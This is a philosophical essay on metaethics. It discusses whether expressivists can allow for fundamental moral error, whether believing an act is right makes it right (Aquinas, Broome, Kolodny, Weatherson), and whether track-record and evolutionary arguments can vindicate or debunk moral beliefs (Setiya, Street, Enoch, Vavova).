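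Bex-Priestley therefore accepts Egan's argument up to line 5 and rejects line 6. He sees two alternatives, both of which deny line 4. One is to hope that all inquiry converges, so that even Caligula would eventually arrive at Edna. The other is to say that settled eccentrics are correct in their own way, which is a kind of relativism. He is unwilling to say that Caligula speaks the truth about torture, so he prefers to claim a guarantee that Caligula lacks.

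He thinks this is less arrogant than it sounds. He still believes that any of his moral judgements might be wrong, and rules out only false ones that he could never correct in ways he would endorse. He doesn't think that other people are cut off from the truth either, but he knows this only from never having met anyone who seemed to be, whereas he knows it about himself in advance. He even counts the guarantee as an advantage. A realist who meets Caligula has to explain why Caligula's moral faculties are defective rather than her own, whereas an expressivist, he says, thinks that she has access to the moral truth "because we must".

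But a thought can be unavoidable without being true, and Caligula could use the same argument. If he became an expressivist, he could not think himself fundamentally mistaken, and he would conclude that Bex-Priestley might be. Bex-Priestley replies that he is in touch with the moral truth because of the features that make him a fairly decent inquirer, not because he is himself. That is a better reason, but Caligula has his own list of those features, and neither of them can tell from the guarantee whether his list is the right one.

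In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) questions whether line 5 describes smugness. He treats smugness as a vice whose opposite is a craven lack of confidence, with a cautious confidence lying between them. People show these traits when they disagree and have to go on living together. Reciprocity is what matters in their conversations. I shouldn't demand that you be readier to change your mind than I am, and an expressivist can follow this rule as well as anyone.

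Lenman admits to being "pretty smug" about his belief that torture is wrong, and doubts that many readers will blame him. People often refuse to doubt an obvious moral claim even when they believe that many others reject it. In *Moral realism, quasi‐realism and moral steadfastness*, Chamberlain argues that quasi-realism, unlike realism, can explain why this is often rational. But Lenman adds that history is full of people who were just as unshakeable about moral beliefs that he firmly rejects.

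Lenman's example of creatures like Caligula is the Others, clever beings in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs strike us as alien and perhaps horrible. We will never have to share a community with them, and he sees no point in declaring them wrong. "Not really, they are just very different", he writes, so he gives up line 4 in their case as well. Gamester asks what he would say if the Others arrived on Earth. The question seems fair, since travelling here wouldn't change what they believe, and it would be odd if it made their beliefs false.

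Lenman's rule of reciprocity is a good rule for how people treat each other, but Egan's argument is about what they can think. Dana and her friend could listen to each other with equal patience and still each be unable to suppose that her own stable beliefs were false.

### Gamester's appeal to indeterminacy

Gamester thinks Bex-Priestley is half right. If Caligula is less sensitive and imaginative than Dana, then by her own standards she has a principled reason to think he may be open to an error that she isn't. But suppose Dana is better informed than her friend, her friend's outlook is more coherent, and Dana's standards don't settle whether being informed or being coherent matters more. Then her only reason to favor her own outlook is that it is hers.

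For such cases, Gamester changes the account of error in line 1. A moral judgement is determinately correct only if inquiry from every reasonable starting point favors it. Roughly, inquiry favors a judgement if, wherever self-improvement has led someone, it can still take her to a point after which she would never give the judgement up. If Dana's inquiry and the friend's favor opposite conclusions, the question has no determinate answer and neither is in error. Gamester compares this to vagueness. Tapping someone's shoulder to get his attention is fine and punching it is wrong, but no exact amount of force divides the two, and further thought won't settle the cases in between.

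This could make many moral questions indeterminate, including the important ones. Gamester replies that a disagreement is fundamental only if no improvement could end it, and he suspects that few disagreements are. For example, he thinks eating meat is wrong, and he expects that those who disagree could change their minds if they were better informed or more sensitive. If he came to think that a reasonable opponent had no such shortcomings, he would become less sure of his own view.

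This is the most attractive of the expressivist replies, because Dana no longer has an advantage over people whose outlooks she respects. But she keeps part of her guarantee. She judges which outlooks are reasonable by her own standards, as improved by her own inquiry, and she can hardly exclude her own outlook. So her stable beliefs may not be determinately true, but they are never determinately false. She now shares this immunity with everyone she would count as reasonable in the long run, a group that still excludes Caligula.

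### Do realists fare better?

Realists can easily explain how a person's deepest moral beliefs could be false. If moral facts don't depend on Dana's attitudes, her belief could remain after every change she would endorse and still be false.

Gamester replies that expressivists can make sense of this too, provided they aren't certain of expressivism. An expressivist can think, "If realism is true, my stable beliefs may be false." In *On the possibility of wholesale moral error*, Akhlaghi (2021) rejects a similar move. He argues that, for all we know, every moral claim is false, and that a theory of ethics has to explain this possibility without relying on a rival theory. He thinks only error theorists and non-naturalists (roughly, robust realists) can do so.

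But Akhlaghi also says that non-naturalism could be true without our knowing it, and that this is why, even if it is true, we can't rule out that all moral claims are false. Expressivism could also be true without our knowing it, so he needs a further reason to deny expressivists the same explanation. His reason is that nothing in their account of moral judgement explains how all moral judgements could be false at once. This is a fair objection to their explanation, but someone who is unsure which theory is true can still wonder whether all moral claims are false.

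Realists have no advantage, however, in detecting a fundamental error. If an argument convinces Dana that one of her moral beliefs is false, and she thinks she has learned something, then the belief wasn't stable, so the error wasn't fundamental. Some realists believe in a faculty of moral intuition that detects moral facts directly. If Dana trusts that faculty, consulting it is one of the changes she would endorse, so a stable belief would survive it. If she doesn't trust it, she won't revise her beliefs on the basis of it.

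Realism also makes the possibility more worrying. Lenman describes Sharon Street's dilemma for realists, which starts from the fact that evolution has strongly influenced our moral tendencies. Either evolution tended to push them towards independent moral truths, a claim Street thinks is bad science, or it didn't, and then we have no reason to expect our moral beliefs to match those truths. She argues that quasi-realists face the same dilemma once they speak of mind-independent moral truth. *The Evolutionary Debunking of Quasi-Realism* (Sinclair and Chamberlain 2022) discusses the continuing debate about whether quasi-realists need to explain why our moral beliefs are generally true, and whether they can.

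Something a person would never have chosen as an improvement could still rid them of a fundamental error. Suppose a fever leaves Caligula able to pity people. He is horrified by what he did and glad that he fell ill. But his gladness is not evidence that he has improved, because the pill could leave Dana just as glad that she took it.

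## Whether believing an act is right makes it right

Most people admire those who follow their conscience, but people with terrible beliefs can follow theirs too. Maximilien Robespierre, the architect of the Reign of Terror in the French Revolution, sent people to the guillotine because he thought he ought to. If everyone ought to do what they believe they ought to do, then Robespierre ought to have kept sending people to the guillotine.

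This is the claim that believing in a duty creates it, so that Dana would have to turn up on Saturday even if she had only imagined her promise. (Her belief could matter in a more ordinary way, for instance if she would lie awake feeling guilty. But then her reason for going would be a good night's sleep.)

### Aquinas on a mistaken conscience

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argues in *Summa Theologiae* 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6, that a mistaken conscience always obliges a person to follow it but often doesn't excuse him for doing so.

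Aquinas argues that a mistaken conscience obliges because people choose an act as they understand it. Suppose a man believes that abstaining from fornication is wrong, and abstains anyway. Aquinas thinks abstaining is good, but the man's choice is bad because he chose what he took to be bad. Other theologians had limited this result to mistakes about morally indifferent acts, such as picking up a leaf, but Aquinas thinks the argument works for acts of every kind.

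But a person who obeys a mistaken conscience may also do wrong. The men who killed the Apostles thought they were serving God, and Aquinas still holds that they chose badly. In Aquinas's view, a mistake excuses someone only if he neither wanted to be ignorant nor was negligent. So he excuses a man who sleeps with a woman he mistakes for his wife, but not a man who thinks he has a duty to sleep with someone else's wife, because everyone ought to know that God's law forbids it. In these examples Aquinas excuses a mistake about the facts but not one about morality, so his view offers little excuse for a sincere fanatic.

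The two answers are consistent because Aquinas holds that a choice is good only if the act is good and the person also sees it as good. A single defect makes the choice bad. Choosing a good act is therefore bad if the person believes the act is bad, and choosing a bad act is still bad even if the person believes the act is good. In *Question Seventeen*, another of his discussions of conscience, he explains that conscience "binds" in the sense that a person sins by not following it, which doesn't mean that a person who follows it acts rightly.

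This seems to leave the fanatic doing wrong whatever he does. Aquinas replies that the fanatic can give up his mistake, because a false conscience binds a person only while he has it, and he can change it without sin. This way out is easier to find if, as Aquinas also believes, everyone grasps the most general moral principles and can't be wrong about them. Even the fanatic then grasps principles that count against his verdict, and fundamental moral error is presumably impossible. But if someone like the ideally coherent Caligula could exist, he couldn't recognize any way out.

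### The bootstrapping argument

Aquinas never concludes that a mistaken belief makes the act itself a duty. A modern argument seems to lead to that conclusion:

1. Rationality requires you to intend to do whatever you believe you ought to do.
2. You ought to do what rationality requires.
3. You believe that you ought to kill your neighbor.
4. So you ought to intend to kill your neighbor.

Shackel (2015), in *The Normativity of Rationality*, gives a short argument of this kind and describes the danger as "bootstrapping rightness out of mere rationality". The argument's conclusion is about an intention, not an act, but it would be odd to hold that you ought to intend to kill someone and ought not to kill them.

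Both general premises are plausible. If Dana believes that she ought to ring her mother but doesn't intend to, her thinking has gone wrong, and most people would agree that we ought to be rational. But the argument applies equally to any act that someone believes she ought to do. Fink, in *The Property of Rationality*, imagines that someone spikes your coffee with a pill that makes you believe you ought to kill yourself. You had no reason to intend this before you drank the coffee, and it is absurd to suppose that the pill has given you one.

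The argument doesn't cover every act a person judges right. If Dana thinks on Friday night that staying at home is merely permissible, line 1 doesn't apply to her. It would apply only if she believed she *ought* to stay at home.

### Narrow and wide scope

The British philosopher John Broome's solution depends on an ambiguity in line 1:

- **Narrow scope.** If you believe you ought to do X, then rationality requires you to intend to do X.
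- **Wide scope.** Rationality requires of you that, if you believe you ought to do X, you intend to do X.

The names refer to how much of the sentence "rationality requires" governs. In the narrow version it governs only the intention, so if you believe that you ought to do X, you can comply only by forming the intention to do it. In the wide version it governs the whole conditional, so rationality requires you not to believe that you ought to do X without intending to do it. You can comply by forming the intention or by dropping the belief.

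With the narrow version, line 2 implies that if you believe you ought to kill your neighbor, you ought to intend to kill him. You do believe it, so line 4 follows. With the wide version, line 2 implies only that you ought to avoid having the belief without the intention. Even combined with the fact that you have the belief, this doesn't imply that you ought to have the intention. That would follow if you *ought* to have the belief, but line 3 doesn't establish that.

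Similarly, nobody ought to leave a cat and a canary loose in the same room. If the cat is already there, it doesn't follow that the owner ought to remove the canary, since he could put the cat out instead. If he ought to leave the canary where it is, he ought to put the cat out. In the same way, since you ought not to intend to kill your neighbor, the wide version implies that you ought to stop believing that you should kill them.

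This is much like Aquinas's advice to the fanatic. But Aquinas thinks a person with a *correct* conscience can't change it without sin, whereas the wide version by itself is neutral between forming the intention and dropping the belief. Which of these a person should do depends on other reasons.

Broome's full statement of the requirement, in *Is rationality normative?* (2007), adds the condition that the person believes she will do the act if and only if she intends to. Without this condition, Dana would be irrational if she believed she ought to sleep for eight hours tonight but formed no intention to, because she expected to sleep that long anyway.

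The solution is less secure when a person can't drop the belief. Shackel notes that some philosophers, including Patricia Greenspan, think that even the wide version doesn't help. Suppose nothing could shake your belief this week that you ought to kill your neighbor. Then the only way to avoid holding that belief without intending to act on it is to intend to kill him. If you ought to avoid that combination no matter what, it seems that you ought to intend to kill him.

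A weaker version of line 2 leads to a less troubling conclusion. Broome distinguishes the claim that you ought to do whatever rationality requires from the claim that you have *a* reason to do it, which other reasons might outweigh. In his example, if having contradictory beliefs would somehow prevent a war, you might have some reason to avoid the contradiction but a much better reason to accept it. On the weaker claim, your unshakeable belief gives you at most a slight reason to intend to kill your neighbor, and the value of his life easily outweighs it.

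Even the claim that we have a slight reason may seem too strong. In 2007 Broome couldn't find a satisfactory argument that we always have a reason to do what rationality requires, and he called himself agnostic on the question. Shackel reports that by 2013 Broome had accepted that we always have such a reason, but admitted he still had no argument for it.

### Is there always a reason to be rational?

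Niko Kolodny argued in a 2005 article, "Why Be Rational?", that some requirements of rationality are narrow in scope and that there is no general reason to comply with them.

His case for narrow scope draws on how people reason. If Dana notices that she believes she ought to ring her mother but doesn't intend to, she can think, "I ought to ring her, so I will." It would be poor reasoning to think, "I'm not going to ring her, so it can't be true that I ought to." Fink explains that one can't reason from a missing intention, because it has no content. Dana could ask whether her mother really wants a call, and drop the belief if the answer is no. But then she would be responding to evidence about her mother, not to the conflict between her belief and her lack of intention.

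If the requirement is narrow, lines 1 to 3 do imply line 4, so Kolodny has to reject line 2. When Dana believes that she ought to kill her neighbor, it will seem to her that she ought to intend to. But it seems that way only because of her belief, which is false. If we tell her that it would be irrational not to form the intention, we are pointing out what follows from her belief, not giving her a reason to kill.

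The bootstrapping argument therefore fails whether Broome or Kolodny is right about scope. Kolodny's conclusion still allows that we usually have good reasons to think clearly, since muddled people miss trains and let down their friends. He denies only that we have a reason to be coherent in every case, including those where coherence would lead us to kill someone.

Broome has a different objection to narrow scope. If Dana believes that she ought to go on Saturday and also believes that she ought to stay at home, the narrow version requires her to intend both. Broome doubts that rationality could require inconsistent things of anyone. Schroeder (2013), in *Scope for Rational Autonomy*, replies that we make the rules of rationality that apply to us, and that irrational people can be expected to make them badly. Making these rules does not by itself let people license their own acts, because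 if Dana breaks one, that shows only that she is incoherent. The question about line 2 remains open, which is whether she has any reason to follow a rule that would have her kill someone.

Shackel (2014), in *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity*, argues that each side has overlooked something. Suppose a man wants to poison his aunt, and the way to do it is to give her cyanide. Plainly he ought not to give it to her. But if he is required only not to combine wanting to poison her with failing to give her cyanide, then he isn't required to do anything in particular, and Shackel thinks we lose the guidance that makes rationality useful.

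Shackel responds by distinguishing two kinds of requirement. Some are like the rules of chess, which determine what counts as a correct move whether or not anyone has a reason to play. Others determine what we really ought to do. Rationality requires the cyanide only in the first sense. In his 2015 article, Shackel adds that what is rational for a person is also what she ought to do if she cares about the right things and has true beliefs. This seems plausible, and it means that being rational can't make up for having murderous aims.

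### Oughts that come from desires

Ventham (2025), in *You Only Get Out What You Put In*, defends the theory that what people ought to do depends on their desires. This seems to allow a great deal of bootstrapping. For example, the theory implies that if Beadie wants to cause harm, she ought to kick a puppy.

Ventham accepts this but argues that such an "ought" has only as much authority as the desire behind it. A would-be philosopher who wants to stay in bed on a cold morning ought to stay there, given that desire, but she also ought to get up, given her more important desire to work. Ventham compares these oughts to physical forces such as gravity, which still acts on someone who is walking across a room. Beadie's ought is immoral because her desire is immoral, and we can criticize both.

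Ventham mentions beliefs as another possible source of bootstrapping, but her argument is mainly about desires. Her reply extends to beliefs fairly easily. On this view, Dana ought to kill her neighbor given her belief, but this "ought" has only as much authority as a false belief can give it.

A desire-based theory can also give a more direct answer. Suppose Dana believes that she ought to kill her neighbor, but killing him would satisfy none of her desires. On this theory, her belief is false. A general desire to do whatever she ought to do wouldn't change that, because killing him would satisfy this desire only if she already ought to do it.

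The theory is less reassuring about people who do want to kill. Ventham says that if the philosopher had no other desires, she ought, all things considered, to stay in bed. By the same reasoning, Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer, ought to torture people. Ventham can say that we can condemn him by our own standards, and she leaves room for a version of the theory in which objective facts make some desires more important than others. But the simple version does, in a sense, license Caligula's torture, though on the basis of his desires rather than his beliefs.

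### Weatherson's normative externalism

Brian Weatherson (2019), in *Normative Externalism*, argues that people should live up to the correct principles rather than to their own. If Dana's principles are good, she should follow them because they are good, and the fact that they are hers adds nothing. Russell (2020), in a review also titled *Normative Externalism*, quotes Weatherson on the opposite case: "If one has bad standards, there need be nothing wrong in violating them."

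Weatherson's main example is Robespierre. It would have been better if Robespierre had failed to live up to his principles, and Weatherson concludes that hypocrisy of this kind isn't a vice. Russell replies that hypocrisy might be a vice only when a person's principles are good. That is a reasonable compromise, but it makes the judgment of hypocrisy depend on whether the principles are good, which is most of what Weatherson wants.

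A fallback view is that people should follow the principles it is *rational* for them to accept. Weatherson tests this with the case of Antoine, who believes that his evidence supports killing some people for playing pranks. If a principle is rational for Antoine whenever it fits his other beliefs and intuitions, his principle may count as rational, and the view faces the same objection as before. If a principle must fit what the evidence really supports, his does not count as rational, but then the standard no longer depends on his own view of the matter. Weatherson can accept this second standard.

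Russell thinks this overlooks a middle position, on which a person should do the best he can. By this standard, both Antoine and Robespierre fell short, Antoine because he hadn't thought hard enough and Robespierre because he ignored what was in front of him. Russell thinks a person isn't to blame if he did his best with the evidence he had and should have had. This resembles Aquinas's condition about negligence but is more generous about moral mistakes. Russell thinks, for instance, that many people who ate meat not long ago were blameless.

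However, a person needs an excuse only if the act was wrong, so having an excuse does not license the act. Russell allows that Weatherson could be right about wrongness, at least in one sense of the word, but mistaken about blame.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a runaway slave is a kind of theft. He feels so guilty that he sets out to report Jim, but when two armed men ask him who is on the raft, he lies to protect his friend. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong.

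If believing in a duty were enough to create it, Huck ought to have handed Jim over, but hardly any reader thinks he should have. On the wide-scope view, Huck's belief conflicts with his intention, and he can resolve the conflict by dropping the belief, as he clearly should. Aquinas could agree that Huck should drop the belief, but would have to say that he chose badly, because he believed he was doing wrong. Weatherson, by contrast, describes Huck as "inadvertently virtuous".

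Weatherson's verdict seems right, but that is partly because Huck acts out of friendship. A man who sincerely believes that eating beef is as bad as murder might order a steak simply because he is hungry. Even if he is wrong and eating beef is fine, it is alarming that he would do something he considers as bad as murder for dinner. Aquinas can easily explain why. An externalist's best reply is probably that ordering the steak reveals something dreadful about the man's character, but that his belief doesn't make eating it wrong. This reply gives a person's own standards some importance in judging *him*, which may be more than Weatherson would like.

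Russell considers a version of the story in which Huck turns Jim in. Suppose that Huck does his best to weigh what his parents, friends and teachers have told him against what he has learned from knowing Jim, and concludes that he should go to the authorities. Russell thinks that Huck would be blameless but that turning Jim in would still be wrong. This explains a sincere mistake better than the bootstrapping argument does, because Jim would be back in slavery however carefully Huck had thought about it.

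### Does externalism give any guidance?

Russell also objects that externalism doesn't help people decide what to do. In one of Weatherson's examples, pranksters threaten to play a prank on Vicky and a hundred other people unless Zania plays one on Vicky herself. Zania can't decide whether preventing so many pranks justifies using Vicky in this way. Weatherson says that she should do it if consequentialism (the view that the best act is the one with the best results) is true, and that she shouldn't if the rival theory is true. He adds that there is nothing more to say about the case. (Some philosophers would have Zania weigh the theories by how likely she thinks each is to be true, which Weatherson rejects as a kind of moral fetishism.)

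Russell is right that this doesn't help Zania. "Follow your conscience" wouldn't help her either, because she hasn't yet decided what she should do. If she had, the advice would only tell her to do what she already believed she should. Russell considers "Do the best you can" as the basic piece of guidance and wonders whether it has the same defect.

Zania needs to think about how the prank would affect Vicky, whether Vicky would agree to it, and how bad it would be for the others. She can do this even if externalism is true, since externalism implies only that she could do it carefully and still get the wrong answer.

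## Using moral beliefs to vouch for moral beliefs

If careful thought can still lead Zania to the wrong answer, she may want to know how good her moral thinking generally is. To judge that from her record, she has to decide which of her past verdicts were true, using the same moral thinking she is trying to assess. Dana did this when she checked a hundred of her verdicts against her moral sense and found no mistakes.

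### The petrol gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the standard example of this kind of check in 2000, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells it. Roxanne drives a car with an accurate petrol gauge. She believes whatever it shows, but she has no idea whether it is reliable. To find out, she looks at the gauge and forms two beliefs, that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. She infers from these that the gauge was right this time. She does the same every day for some months. The gauge is right every time, so she concludes that it is reliable.

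Roxanne's procedure is worthless because it could not have exposed a faulty gauge. If the needle had been stuck at "full", she would still have recorded an unbroken run of successes. Yet each step looks respectable. She can see what the gauge reads, her beliefs about the tank are true because the gauge is accurate, and generalizing from a long run of successes is ordinary induction.

Checking the gauge against a dipstick would have been a real test. Suppose a bad gauge would match the dipstick one time in five by luck. The chance of ten matches in a row would then be about one in ten million if the gauge is bad, but nearly certain if it is good, so ten matches would be strong evidence that it is good. But when Roxanne compares the gauge with beliefs she got from the gauge, ten matches are certain whether it is good or bad. If she started out 50 per cent confident that the gauge was good,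 she should still be 50 per cent confident at the end.

The philosopher William Alston called this fault epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source of belief to argue that it is reliable. It differs from logical circularity, in which the conclusion appears among the premises. Roxanne's premises are about particular days, and none of them is that the gauge is reliable. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared such arguments to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

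Bondy's *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* counts an argument as epistemically circular only if nobody has checked its premises independently. By this definition, most real track records are not circular. Even a careless driver has some independent check on her fuel gauge, because she sees the needle sink as she drives and rise when she fills the tank.

Bondy's main objection to circular arguments is that people can use them to defend unreliable sources too. A fortune-teller can look into her crystal ball to learn what happened yesterday, then look again to learn whether the ball was right. So if Roxanne has no other reason to trust her petrol gauge, its agreement with itself doesn't give her one. Petrol gauges are usually more reliable than crystal balls, but Roxanne would have to learn that from somewhere else. That would then be her reason for trusting the gauge,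 and her months of notes would add nothing.

### Too easy or impossible

It is harder to say which rule Roxanne broke. Suppose we require her to know that the gauge is reliable before she can learn anything from it. She can check it with a dipstick. But she reads the dipstick with her eyes, so by the same rule she must first know that her eyes are reliable. She might check them by touch, and touch by something else, but she will run out of sources, as would anyone else, so the rule would stop everyone from knowing anything. Ancient sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion. We need a reliable source to tell which beliefs are true, but we need to know that some of a source's beliefs are true to tell whether it is reliable.

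Reliabilists reject the rule. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable source, whether or not the believer knows the source is reliable. On this view, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank are justified, and so is her conclusion about the gauge. Stewart Cohen argued that this makes knowledge too easy, and that the problem affects every theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. Other theories require a person to gain knowledge from a source and knowledge of its reliability together, once her beliefs fit together well enough. These theories do no better, because Roxanne could meet that requirement by going through the same steps.

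Alston was willing to allow circular arguments for perception, memory and reasoning, because he thought we had no other way to support them. But he remarks that they give us "a stone instead of bread", since they don't tell us which sources to trust. If perception is reliable, we can use its record to show that it is, but the same is true of crystal-ball gazing.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers two explanations of what is wrong with such arguments. One is that they can't persuade anyone who doubts the source, because that person will also doubt the premises. The other is that they can't restore trust once there is a reason for doubt. If a mechanic tells Roxanne that her gauge comes from a faulty batch, reading the gauge can't restore her trust in it. Both points are correct, but Roxanne's method still seems bad in Vogel's story, where she has no reason to doubt the gauge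 and nobody to persuade.

A natural compromise is to let people rely on their basic sources of belief without prior proof, but to deny that a source's agreement with itself adds any support. In ethics, this would let Dana rely on her belief that cruelty is wrong without counting it as a success for her moral sense. The compromise is incomplete, because if she may believe that she was right on Monday and that she was right on Tuesday, it is unclear why she may not conclude that she was right both times.

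### Setiya's track-record argument

Suppose Dana's cousin torments a cat, and Dana reasons, "I judged that what he did was wrong. It was wrong. So I was right again." After a hundred cases like this, she concludes that her moral sense is reliable.

Dana can't measure right and wrong directly, but she can make some independent checks. She can check facts, such as whether her friend really hired a van. She can also compare her verdicts with each other. If she thinks it is fine for her to read her sister's letters but outrageous for her sister to read hers, and there is no relevant difference between the cases, then her moral sense has made a mistake, even if we don't know which verdict is false. Such checks can reveal that her moral sense is unreliable without assuming that any particular moral belief is true. Passing them is much weaker evidence that it is reliable, since her verdicts could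 fit together and still be systematically wrong.

Kieran Setiya defends a more careful version of the track-record argument in his book *Knowing Right from Wrong*. Kurth (2013), in a review with the same title, explains that Setiya is answering a challenge inspired by Hartry Field. If moral facts don't depend on what we think, it seems inexplicable that our moral beliefs should match them, and if I know that a match would be inexplicable, I should doubt that there is one. Setiya replies that I should doubt it only if I have no other evidence of a match, and he thinks the truth of my moral beliefs is such evidence.

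This sounds like Roxanne's method, but Setiya thinks it differs because of what counts as evidence in ethics. The evidence that the cousin acted wrongly is that the cat was in pain and that he did it for fun, not that Dana judged the act wrong or that it seemed wrong to her. Any act like that is necessarily wrong, so these facts support the conclusion that his was. Dana can infer from the cat's pain that the act was wrong, and then that she judged correctly, without using her own reliability as a premise.

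Setiya's argument therefore doesn't beg the question in the sense of assuming its conclusion. Critics object that it is still epistemically circular, like Roxanne's reasoning, which didn't assume its conclusion either. Dana has to make a moral judgement to get from "the cat was in pain" to "it was wrong", and her only source for that judgement is the moral sense she is testing. Someone who thought pain was good could start from the same facts about the cat, conclude that the cousin acted rightly, and give himself the same perfect score.

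Setiya can answer that this person's score is unjustified, because an animal's pain is not evidence that hurting it was right. That is surely true, but we know it from thinking about pain, not from the tally of past successes. Kurth objects that the links between non-moral facts and moral ones need justification too. He finds that Setiya's justification relies on a general account of moral knowledge and an optimistic view of human nature, which together leave too much unexplained.

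Setiya doesn't think a good record is enough for knowledge. If Dana's moral beliefs were true by accident, she wouldn't know that they were true. He thinks moral knowledge is possible only if human nature disposes us to believe moral truths. He means this in the same sense that human beings have thirty-two teeth, though many people have fewer. So it could be true even if most people's moral beliefs were false. His view therefore allows for moral error, which he thinks simpler theories rule out by making anyone who understands the word "right" generally reliable about what is right. Because it allows for such error, it gives Dana little assurance that her own moral beliefs are true.

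### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Perhaps human nature instead disposes us to believe whatever helped our ancestors have children. Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from this possibility and sets out the dilemma for moral realists that Lenman described.

A creature that saw danger as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. And people in very different cultures do tend to think that survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return kindness. Hardly anyone holds the opposite beliefs that Street asks us to imagine, such as that being treated well by someone is a reason to harm him. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have helped them.

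Street argues that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs indirectly. It worked on unreflective inclinations, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young, and these influenced the beliefs that people later formed with the help of language and culture. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and the mothers might not resent them for it. She admits that this history is speculative and makes her argument conditional on its outlines being right.

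A realist might say that these evolutionary pressures had nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck, so most of our moral beliefs are probably false. The realist can reply that people have also been thinking critically about their values for thousands of years, and could have corrected their course. But Street points out that we can only assess some of our values by relying on others. If evolution distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones we use to make corrections.

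The realist might say instead that our ancestors survived partly because they could see moral truths, much as cheetahs survived because they could run fast. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a rival hypothesis is better. A Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect, and a hand jerks back from a hot surface, because these responses were useful. The belief that we should return favors also connects a situation with a useful response. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. Street thinks it is also clearer and tells us more about why we ended up with these values and not others.

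She concludes that we should give up realism, not morality. If moral truths depend in some way on our attitudes, it is no coincidence that our attitudes lead us towards them. But a realist now has the problem Roxanne would have had if she had learned that the manufacturer designed her gauge to keep drivers calm.

### Survival as a third factor

David Enoch, who defends robust realism, agrees that realists have to explain why our beliefs about what is good or right match the independent truths. Enoch's *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010) offers an explanation based on evolution itself. When two things match, it is often because one of them causes the other. But two clocks may agree because the same person set them both. Philosophers call Enoch's explanation, and others like it, a third-factor reply. His third factor is survival:

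1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Evolution pushed our ancestors to value what helped them survive.
3. So evolution pushed them to value things that are at least somewhat good.

On this account, our values roughly match the good, although neither produced the other. The match isn't luck, and our ancestors didn't need to perceive any moral truths. Reflection can then improve on this reasonably good start.

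Other realists start from different moral assumptions, such as Erik Wielenberg's that we have rights and Derek Parfit's that pain is bad. Ronald Dworkin suggested that we could count it as good luck that our useful beliefs are also true. Vavova criticizes Street's argument in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, but she admits that there is something fishy about such replies, most obviously Dworkin's. Evolution would have given us the belief that survival is good whether or not it was true. Street calls the replies "trivially question-begging".

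The inhabitants of an imaginary planet think that pain is good. Perhaps their young grow a protective shell only where someone has injured them, so parents who liked hurting their children had more grandchildren. One of their philosophers writes, "Pain is good. Evolution pushed our ancestors to value pain. So evolution pushed them to value something good." Her argument has the same form as Enoch's, and what she says about evolution is true of her planet.

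In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) discusses creatures who value pain and accepts that the correct moral outlook would have to have the same structure as theirs. He finds nothing wrong with that structure and writes that "they're just wrong on the substance". He wants to show that someone who starts with ordinary moral beliefs, and then learns where they came from, has no need to abandon them, though he doesn't expect to convert the creatures or a committed sceptic. He quotes Parfit's example of a despot who orders us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. We would fail, but that wouldn't show that the clock was wrong.

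Street replies that such a realist is like someone who insists, without independent evidence, that she has won the New York Lottery, since there are countless coherent moral outlooks and at most one is correct. Chappell answers that we give lottery tickets equal chances because we know how the draw works, and no draw settled whether pain is bad. He thinks pain is far more likely to be bad than good, and he sees no reason to start by treating the two as equally likely.

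This seems a good answer to the lottery comparison. Chappell also argues that anyone who says realists *ought* to think they are probably mistaken is assuming a mind-independent "ought", and so assuming realism. That doesn't follow, because Street could appeal to standards of evidence that realists already accept.

The alien philosopher could adopt Chappell's defence word for word. The defence wouldn't license her to hurt anyone, because if pain is bad, her argument has a false premise. But neither her argument nor Enoch's gives anyone a new reason to believe its first premise. Enoch's argument shows only that if survival is good, it is no miracle that our values are roughly right. That is a real reply to anyone who thinks realism makes moral knowledge impossible. It is much less help to someone who already has a reason to distrust her moral sense, just as looking at the gauge doesn't help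 Roxanne after she has spoken to the mechanic.

In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk considers whether realists could do better. He assumes for the sake of argument that evolution gives us a reason to distrust all our moral beliefs. He then examines the philosopher Andrew Moon's proposal for how people can answer such reasons, and concludes that it doesn't work for morality. Klenk acknowledges that his assumption is controversial, and that realists who could refute it wouldn't need Moon's proposal.

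### Lack of proof and evidence of error

Vavova rejects that assumption. She distinguishes the complaint that we have no good reason to think our moral beliefs are true from the complaint that we have good reason to think they are mistaken. Vavova (2014) shows in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* that writers have used the name "evolutionary debunking" for quite different challenges.

The complaint that we lack a good reason to think our moral beliefs are true depends on the principle that nobody can rationally keep a belief without such a reason. "Good" has to mean "independent" here, or Parfit could cite the badness of pain. But if we apply the principle to perception, we have to set aside everything we have learned through our senses, because we can check our eyes against our ears but have nothing to check all our senses against at once. We would also lose the theory of evolution,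 which rests on observation. So the principle rules out nearly everything we believe, even without any appeal to evolution, and moral realists are no worse off than anyone else.

Evidence of error is more threatening, but also harder to find. To argue that evolution led us *away* from the moral truth, we need some idea of what the moral truth is. We can't say whether caring for one's children is a mistake if we set aside every moral belief, but if we keep some, we can use them to correct the others. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, uses this to pose a dilemma for the debunker, arguing that either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we have one and can correct them. For instance, evolution may well have made people suspicious of strangers. We consider this a distortion because we think strangers matter too, and once we notice it, we can try to correct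 for it.

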